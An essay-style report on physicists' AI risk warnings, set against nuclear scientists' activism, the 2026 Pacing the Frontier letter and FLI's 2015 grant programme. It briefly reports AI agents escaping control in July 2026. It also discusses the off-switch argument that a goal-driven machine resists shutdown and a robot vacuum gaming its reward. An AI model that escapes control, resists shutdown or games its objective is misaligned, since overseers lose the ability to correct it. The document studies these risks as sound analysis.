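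The principle also covers only what people may ignore, and leaves open what they should do. After the attacks of September 2001, Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, reportedly held that the government should respond to a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as though it were a certainty. That reasoning treats a probability high enough to deserve attention as high enough to justify drastic action. Pinker's example of the Iraq war shows what can follow. When a precaution can also do great harm, as a long delay to useful medicine might, even a small chance of that harm deserves attention too.

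The Challenger inquiry does suggest a useful role for a famous physicist. Richard Feynman was not a rocket engineer, but as a member of the commission investigating the accident, he asked engineers for their own estimates of the risk of failure and published the gap between their figures and management's. He used his fame to bring expert knowledge to the public and did not ask anyone to trust his instincts about rockets. Physicists who warn about AI are justified when they do the same, as Tegmark did by sharing a stage with Bengio.

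### Attention to present harms

Even an accurate warning may do harm if it draws attention and money away from people AI is already hurting. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, counted six black people among an estimated 8,500 at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016. She wrote afterwards that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT reported on programs, already on sale, that identify a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

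Price replies that governments should deal with both kinds of risk, since the rules they write now will limit what they can do later, though he concedes that time and money are finite. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also discusses the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction, one of several arguments that sceptics make in the popular media. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works on European policy for FLI, so the article does not come from a neutral party. Philosophical analysis can clarify what the claim assumes, but data are needed to show whether people's attention works that way.

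Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about catastrophic threats from AI and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks. Reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Across the experiments, people worried more about the immediate harms than about extinction.

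This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that worry about one danger leaves less room for worry about another, but it doesn't show what happens to money and official time. Participants gave up nothing by reading a few headlines, whereas a foundation that spends a million dollars on superintelligence can't spend the same million on biased software. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the message but not who delivered it, so their results don't show whether a warning from Hawking would have had a different effect from one by an unknown engineer.

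European legislation gives little support to the objection that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, a year after such warnings were widely reported. Most of its rules concern uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and a smaller part covers the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators might have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, but the warnings did not stop them from acting.

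## Whether nuclear scientists' activism is a good model for AI

Feynman passed on what engineers knew, whereas the physicists who built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, America's secret wartime programme, had the knowledge themselves. Some of them spent decades trying to limit what governments did with it. *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* (The Atlantic, 2023) presents them as the example that AI developers should follow. They failed at most of what they tried in the first ten years, but did better later with different methods.

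### Secrecy, a warning and a petition

In London in 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which one neutron makes a nucleus release two more, each of those does the same to another nucleus, and the energy released grows at every step. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists found in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, he asked physicists in other countries to stop publishing on the subject so that the Nazis would not learn how to make a bomb. This could work only if everyone agreed, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its measurements in the spring of 1939. American journals began holding back such papers in 1940, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin in 1942.

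Szilard also turned to the American government, helping to write a letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The letter told President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. At first it produced only a committee with a tiny budget. The Atlantic credits it with launching the Manhattan Project, but British calculations in 1941 probably did more to persuade Washington to pursue a bomb. Germany never came close to building one, so the fear that started the Americans racing turned out to be mistaken.

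The Chicago laboratory that ran the first reactor had finished most of its work on the bomb by the spring of 1945, and its scientists had time to think about how the government would use it. That June seven of them signed a report to the Secretary of War. James Franck chaired the group, which included Szilard and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. They argued that other countries would have the bomb within a few years, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control.

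Four senior physicists advising the government, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, replied within days that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb had created. Brooks later said much the same about Hawking and AI, but the four physicists were talking about a weapon they had helped build.

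On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, held the petition until 1 August, and Truman never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, and the army kept the petition classified for more than a decade. The 70 signatories did not speak for all their colleagues. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that month, only 13 per cent wanted no military use of the bomb in the war.

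The Common Dreams opinion piece *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* concludes that scientists have considerable influence. In 1945 they had this influence only while the government needed them to build the bomb, and they had lost most of it by the time they objected.

### The *Bulletin* and its clock

Once the war was over, the scientists could speak in public. In December 1945 Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine whose founders also include Einstein and Oppenheimer. Scientists lobbied successfully against a bill that would have given the army a large say over atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. *One World or None*, a book of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller that year, according to The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*. The scientists had less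 success abroad. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control, under which it would have had to accept inspection while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working.

In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for the *Bulletin*'s cover with its hands at seven minutes to midnight, a position she chose mostly because it looked good. Since then the editors, and later a board of experts, have moved the hands to show how near they think humanity is to catastrophe. The setting is a judgement rather than a measurement. Hawking and Rees both spoke in London in January 2007 when the *Bulletin* moved the clock to five minutes to midnight.

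On 27 January 2026 the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, the closest it has ever been. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes AI as a significant and disruptive technology, and notes that investment was growing fast and that companies were using language models in critical processes despite doubts about their accuracy. The board also called for international guidelines on AI, according to a press release reposted by CNDP India (2026). *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (The Journal, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists the use of AI without adequate controls after nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. The board's position is closer to Rees's than to Tegmark's, because it treats AI as one danger among several. The board sets a single time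 for all of these dangers, so nobody can tell how much of the four-second change is due to AI.

### From a manifesto to private meetings

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT. Its designers had expected about six million. The fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In response, the philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a manifesto, which he presented in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories included Einstein, who had signed a few days before his death, and Joliot-Curie, a communist whose name helped show that the appeal did not come from only one side in the Cold War. Joseph Rotblat also signed. He had left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb.

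The signatories asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and asked scientists to meet and assess the danger. Governments largely ignored the first request. The second led 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, to meet in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. They talked in private as individuals and took their ideas home to their governments. The Pugwash conferences have continued since.

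In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Historians disagree about how much credit scientists deserve. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives much of it to a worldwide protest movement in which scientists were prominent. The chemist Linus Pauling got more than 11,000 scientists to sign a petition against testing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, so a treaty might have followed even without the campaign.

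The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), finds that the private contacts gave reformers in Moscow ideas and arguments. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested monitoring underground tests with sealed automatic seismometers, known as black boxes, to reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the idea and offered two or three inspections a year. Washington wanted more, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, banning only tests that each country could detect from outside the other's territory. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

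Scientists probably had more influence on the 1972 treaty limiting defences against missiles. Soviet leaders had at first seen such defences as harmless. From 1964 American scientists told their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash that each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences, and Evangelista argues that this helped to change the leaders' minds. The historian Paul Rubinson is less impressed by what scientists achieved in the United States. In *Redefining Science* (2016), he concludes that the American government withstood them by dismissing moral objections to nuclear weapons as unscientific.

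The scientists therefore seem to have helped limit the arms race without coming close to stopping it, since the world had some 70,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s. They were also slow. The first test ban came 18 years after Szilard's petition. Tegmark told Democracy Now! in July 2026 that the leaders of AI companies mostly expected AGI within about two years, and some within five. If those leaders are even roughly right, a campaign as slow as Pugwash would come too late.

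### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The bomb's designers also had to consider whether testing it might kill everyone. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy from fusion would heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to consult Compton, who led the Chicago work. The physicist Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, and said in 1982 that he hadn't believed the idea "from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

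The reaction could spread only if each newly heated layer of air gained energy faster than it lost it. Nitrogen nuclei would release energy by colliding and fusing. The layer would lose energy mainly through electrons, which take heat from the nuclei and radiate it as X-rays. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that most of the energy would escape.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a report dated August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that practically every pair that touched would react. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at just over 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. To sustain a reaction at that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 60 metres in radius, because the fast particles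 that fusion produces would escape from a smaller one. This would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, compared with the roughly one kilogram that split in the first test.

A larger fireball would lose still more energy, because escaping X-rays would take energy from the hot electrons. The physicists concluded that this effect, Compton scattering, would make a chain reaction in air "impossible", in a passage reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* But in the opening lines, quoted in *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, they wrote only that no such reaction was "likely to be started". They ended by asking for further work, because the argument was complex and rested on few experiments.

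*Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* dates this report to six months before the first test, but it came out a year after the test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, so the wartime reasoning was probably similar. The 1946 report stayed secret until 1973. Until then, the public had only articles such as Bethe (1946), in the *Bulletin*, on whether a bomb could ignite the air or the sea. According to *Physics Today*, some weapons scientists kept worrying as bombs grew larger and the estimated safety margin shrank. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that no bomb could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

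All this work compared energy gained with energy lost, so a ratio of 1.6 is not a probability. The odds people often quote for the disaster come from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, and accounts of them differ. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. Nautilus reports that he would let the project go ahead only if the odds were below three in a million, which is nine times as high as one in three million. According to *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, he wanted all work to stop if there was even the slightest chance of the disaster.

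Three in a million is the more believable version, because "slightly less" is a more natural way to compare a result with a limit than to report a result by itself. But Bethe said Compton never saw the calculations, and nobody seems to have found a calculation that gives either number. If Compton set a limit of three in a million, it was 30 times the limit Price proposes for AI.

The physicists were mainly unsure whether they had made a mistake. The designers of the 1954 hydrogen bomb underestimated its power by a factor of 2.5 because they thought one form of lithium would hardly react. An error that large would have more than used up a margin of 1.6. The margin was safer than it looks because the physicists had exaggerated the danger at each step, and because no bomb came near the temperature at which the margin was narrowest.

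### Tegmark's Compton constant

Tegmark named his Compton constant after this episode. He wants AI companies to rigorously calculate the probability that a superintelligence would escape human control, according to a Guardian report archived on News Sniffer as *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. But there is no accepted theory of how a superintelligence would behave, whereas the bomb's designers knew how nuclei repel each other and how hot electrons lose energy.

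Estimates of the risk are personal judgements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that no scientific method exists for calculating the odds that AI will kill humanity. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the probability of catastrophe at 99 per cent or more. In Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*, Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says it is above 10 per cent within the next decade.

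Tegmark's demand could still be useful if it made companies publish their assumptions, as Teller's group eventually did, so that outsiders could look for mistakes. A percentage without those assumptions would be of little use. Compton's own figure became famous without anyone knowing where it came from.

### What carries over to AI

Unlike Hawking and Rees, the nuclear scientists had helped to build the technology and knew secrets about it. Employees of AI companies, who work with models that the public has not seen, are a closer match. They are also freer to speak. When Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, he had to keep his reasons from his colleagues. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 so that he could voice his concerns. According to Nautilus, he wrote online that week that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Hubinger,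 who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed.

In 1945 one government controlled the whole Manhattan Project and could have stopped it with a single order. Several companies are now building advanced AI, and each expects to lose ground if it slows down alone. They are more like the superpowers in the 1950s than the scientists in Chicago, which makes the test ban a better precedent than Szilard's petition. Their critics are better placed than Szilard in one respect, because governments can regulate private companies, while nobody outside the government could regulate the Manhattan Project.

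Hiroshima also showed that the danger was real, and after August 1945 people argued about who should control the bomb, no longer about whether it would work. Developers improve AI in steps, and after each one a sceptic can reasonably say that nothing terrible has happened yet. The closest thing to a public demonstration so far is the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which did limited damage. Other countries can also detect the fallout from a nuclear explosion in the air. A training run leaves no such trace, although its data centre is hard to hide.

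Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which only large plants can produce. Soviet spies obtained detailed plans of the American bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still took until 1949 to test a copy because it had to build the plants first. A thief who copies a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, so Aguirre's controls on chips would help much less after a model leaked.

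The last difference may matter most in politics. A test ban took away nothing that ordinary people used. Millions of people use AI and investors expect to profit from it, so limits would cause losses that voters can feel. The contrast is incomplete, since officials in the 1940s also promised that atomic energy would bring prosperity. The Irish physicist J. D. Bernal wrote in The Nation in 1945 that the public doubted them because people knew little about atoms but had "considerable experience of the behavior of men".

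### The 1945 petition and Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Jared Kaplan, the former theoretical physicist whose work on scaling helped to make AI progress more predictable. Szilard's petition had no comparable support from senior leaders. Compton, who ran the Chicago project, didn't sign it, and Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, opposed its circulation there.

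The signatories were still a small minority. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes one count, based on workforce figures from LinkedIn, that put them at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some of those 267 may have feared for their jobs, even though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

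Szilard's group had asked for one decision within weeks. The AI employees who signed Pacing the Frontier (2026) asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves and improve faster than people could understand or control, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complained that they were playing down the danger. He said officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed over whether its chance of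 collapse was 2 per cent or 90.

Soares is right that the wording is mild, but a modest request was easier to sign, and the Pugwash scientists had made a similar one. Their black boxes were also tools for checking an agreement that did not yet exist. But the seismologists knew what signal they were looking for, while the AI employees would first have to agree whether to measure computing power, a model's capabilities or the share of research that AI does by itself.

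One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared a race to automate AI research to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". The comparison is apt because both processes grow if each step produces, on average, more than one further step. In a reactor, this average is the number of new fissions each fission causes, which physicists call the multiplication factor. Before Fermi ran the first reactor in December 1942, he had measured the factor in a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite, so he knew almost exactly how large a pile would sustain a reaction. AI companies have no equally reliable measurement of how much each generation of AI speeds up development of the next.

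Truman never answered Szilard, but the AI employees got a response within a day. OpenAI said that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic said that its own research pointed to a need for tools to do so, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. President Trump told reporters that week that his government was "looking at controls", but that he did not want to restrict the companies and risk coming second to China. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman later said that companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

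In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three of the strictest state laws on AI safety called on the companies themselves to pace development together until safety work caught up. The employees had asked Washington for help because they believed competition would stop their companies from doing this alone.

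## What the 2015 research priorities letter and first grants achieved

In January 2015, FLI organised a letter that asked only for research. It brought in $10 million within days, and FLI used most of the money for what it calls the first peer-reviewed grant competition in AI safety.

### Four days in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference, The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges, in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports that 79 people attended and that Tallinn alone paid for the meeting. The guests came from groups that seldom met. They included the three founders of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, as well as economists, lawyers, Elon Musk, and people who had warned about superintelligence for years, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

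Tegmark was the only physicist on the eleven-member scientific committee, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The others were an economist and nine people from AI, including Stuart Russell and all three DeepMind founders. A month earlier, newspapers had counted another member, Murray Shanahan, among those who disagreed with Hawking.

The organisers wanted the people building AI to talk with the people worried about it, and to agree on research that both groups thought worth doing. They invited no journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, promising that nobody would share a participant's remarks without permission. They did not announce the conference until it was over, as *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, noted. Company researchers could therefore admit to doubts without seeing them sensationalised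 in the press.

The programme gave three hours each to economics, human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The session on the intelligence explosion was subtitled "science or fiction?", and its speakers included Bostrom and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The participants agreed that some research was already worth starting and helped draft a list of it, without having to agree on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction.

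### Wording that both camps could sign

FLI published the letter on 12 January. In four paragraphs, the signatories said that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, that researchers should work on making it robust and beneficial, and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They didn't mention superintelligence or extinction, or ask anyone to stop building anything.

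Tegmark circulated the letter to find common ground. People who feared superintelligence could sign because controlling it would require this research. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI institute in Seattle and thought the press was maligning his field, could sign because the research would also help make self-driving cars safe. Hawking and LeCun, another sceptic, also signed. By the end of the year, more than 8,600 people had signed.

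A signature therefore showed support for research but revealed little about what the signatory feared. FLI was less careful when it invited grant applications ten days later. It cited the letter, then warned that creating human-level AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", a statement many signatories would not have endorsed. FLI took that line almost word for word from the 2014 article by Hawking, Tegmark and their co-authors.

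A list of research priorities accompanied the letter and later appeared in a journal as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) began with topics that did not require a belief in superintelligence. In economics, they wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order. In law, they asked who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone. They wrote that if such cars halved the 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, the makers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved.

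For computer scientists, they divided the work into four parts:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification doesn't also do something unwanted.
- Security means keeping intruders from manipulating the system.
- Control means letting people correct the system once it is running.

Verification means proving that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A correct proof does not establish validity, because the system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible, which it can do by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. A proof that the robot meets this requirement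 would not reveal that the designer should have asked for a clean floor.

The long-term part extended the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. One new difficulty was verifying a system that rewrites itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine that relies on proofs has no straightforward way to show that an equally powerful successor reasons reliably.

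"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified this work by arguing only that the chance of success in building such systems was not negligible. It cited two experts who had wrongly dismissed new technologies. Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, and Richard Woolley, a predecessor of Rees as Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Two mistakes don't show how often experts are wrong, and AI researchers have more often erred by expecting too much, but the argument needed only a small probability. The paper compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. The comparison is slightly too favourable to research, because an insurer pays out after a fire, whereas a research programme may find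 nothing useful.

### Musk's gift and the competition

On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted the announcement, in which he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them. He had been warning about AI since 2014 and had attended the conference, so his concern predated the letter, but the letter showed that respected researchers shared it and gave him a list of things to fund.

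The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited applications on 22 January and set a 1 March deadline for short proposals, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015). Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project lasting up to three years, and up to $1.5 million for a centre on AI policy. Applicants had to aim to make AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. FLI prioritised work that would still matter if AI came to greatly exceed its abilities at the time.

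Applicants first submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. Reviewers then chose which of them could submit full proposals of up to 15 pages. Outside experts assessed these proposals, and a panel met in late June to rank them. A charitable foundation in Silicon Valley held the money and paid the grants on FLI's advice, which may be why so little of Musk's gift appears in FLI's own spending.

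Nearly 300 applicants asked for $105 million in all. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had followed the competition from the start. It decided that good proposals would be rejected for lack of money, so it added $1,186,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). One of Open Philanthropy's advisers, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, joined the review panel.

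On 1 July FLI announced 37 awards worth about $7 million. The amounts in its annual report add up to $6.7 million, but the report gives a total of $7.1 million, and FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives $6.5 million. The $7.1 million figure is close to the $7.2 million available, so it may include costs or money that FLI had set aside. The table groups the awards by their titles and summaries, and a few could fit in another row.

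| Topic | Awards | Total | Largest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, human values and oversight | 10 | $1,535,000 | Stuart Russell, Berkeley: $343,000 |
| Centre for AI policy | 1 | $1,500,000 | Nick Bostrom, Oxford: $1,500,000 |
| Robustness, security and explanation | 7 | $1,260,000 | Percy Liang, Stanford: $255,000 |
| Ethical rules for machines | 3 | $675,000 | Francesca Rossi, Padua: $275,000 |
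| Law, economics and professional ethics | 5 | $655,000 | Michael Wellman, Michigan: $200,000 |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $449,000 | Wendell Wallach, Yale: $180,000 |
| Formal verification | 3 | $338,000 | André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon: $200,000 |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $294,000 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, Oxford: $120,000 |

By this grouping, technical research got 57 per cent of the money, a little more than the half FLI had expected. Education and conferences got 7 per cent, about half their expected share.

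### Four of the projects

Russell's grant funded work on getting machines to pursue human values. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues examined the argument, used by both Hawking and Tegmark, that a machine with a goal will resist being switched off. They found that a machine need not resist if it is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of +2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot leaves the decision to an owner who knows which case is true, the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10, or +6, so the robot does best to leave its off switch working.

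The advantage shrinks as the robot grows more certain or if the owner makes mistakes. The result also assumes that the robot cares about what its owner wants, and Aguirre thinks nobody knows how to ensure that. Still, the result replaced a vague fear with a condition researchers can study. The FLI grant was one of several sources of funding for Russell's group.

Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to study how to infer people's preferences from their behavior. Existing methods wrongly assumed that people plan perfectly. In a paper with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, Evans considered someone who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. An algorithm that assumes perfect planning will conclude that he wanted doughnuts all along, while one that allows for temptation can infer that he would rather have kept to his plan. The examples were tiny simulated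 towns with a few restaurants, which is far from an AI learning "the entirety of human values", a possibility raised in the project's summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

One of the smallest awards, $50,000, went to Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if asked. In 2017 Christiano, by then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind published a method that had much in common with this idea. A person watches pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair, and the system learns to predict these choices and act on them. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. Christiano's co-authors included Amodei and Shane Legg, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train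 ChatGPT.

It is unclear how much of this the grant paid for, since Christiano was already thinking about the problem and OpenAI had its own money. It is also unclear whether the result made the world safer. Learning from human choices made language models more polite and more likely to follow instructions, but also much easier to sell, which probably sped up the race that Tegmark now wants to stop.

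FLI's grant of $49,310 helped sustain AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The published summary described plans to compare brains with supercomputers and to look for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. The group's most influential work turned out to be its surveys, which began in 2016 with one that drew 352 replies. Both sides now quote the group's figures.

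### Who was chosen, and what was missed

Thirteen of the 37 lead recipients had been at the conference, judging by the names under its group photograph. Their awards came to $3.3 million, half of the total. Bostrom's award made up almost half of that $3.3 million and paid for a joint project between his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded. Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the research priorities, worked at Bostrom's institute and helped FLI run the competition.

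None of this proves favouritism, because few people worked on AI safety in 2015, FLI had invited most of the best known, and outside reviewers judged the proposals. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the panel's last meeting, thought the decisions favoured neither established academics nor the existing safety community. But it disclosed that it had ties to the applicants. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which won $250,000, shared a house with two Open Philanthropy analysts.

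Open Philanthropy's other criticisms were more practical. FLI had told finalists that a $100,000 project had a much better chance than one asking for $250,000, and the median award was $125,000. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds, possibly because the reward no longer justified the work of applying. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was under-represented. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions a deep network. It belongs to Fuxin Li's $121,642 project on recognising when such a network is about to be wrong.

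This looks like the most serious gap in hindsight, because deep learning produced the systems that now worry people. But FLI wanted variety because nobody knew which methods would lead to advanced AI. The work on learning from people was easy to apply to neural networks, though proofs about idealised self-improving agents have so far been much less applicable.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had said it would spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's programme on whatever proved most promising. It ran a second round in 2018, this time on AGI. Its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records that 181 teams asked for $47 million and ten received a total of $2 million. Applicants received about 4 per cent of what they had asked for, down from 6 per cent in 2015. FLI said in its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* that the field had grown considerably since the first round, and the smaller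 share of requests funded is consistent with that.

The second round again supported much theoretical work. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received $276,000 for a formal study of how to control "universal AI", an idealised agent that no real computer could run. Peter Stone at the University of Texas received $200,000 for work on robots that must cooperate with partners they have never met, which the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* describes as a recent area of research. Each round was much smaller than the $25 million programme that FLI started in 2021, the year of Buterin's gift.

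### Whether AI safety became respectable

Tegmark said in his introduction to the 2015 report that FLI had helped the "beneficial AI movement go mainstream" that year. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later called the conference a turning point, according to *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. Both had reasons to hold these views, since Tegmark ran the programme and Soares's institute received one of the grants.

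The recipients are better evidence, because it is hard to call a subject disreputable when prominent AI researchers take money to study it and say so publicly. Tom Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society in the field, and Manuela Veloso was a past president. Rossi was president of the body that runs the leading international AI conference. In Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), Dietterich explained that his project would study "unknown unknowns", situations that a system's designers had not anticipated, in which the system should act cautiously and ask for help.

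But some AI researchers had taken the long-term future of AI seriously before FLI existed. In 2008 and 2009 an AAAI panel chaired by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Selman studied it. Horvitz also launched Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which he introduced in an essay that *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024) dates to 2014. Horvitz and Selman then joined the committee for Puerto Rico. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark called their list a natural continuation of such efforts. Without the physicists, senior AI researchers would probably have held more meetings of this kind, though perhaps not with $10 million in funding.

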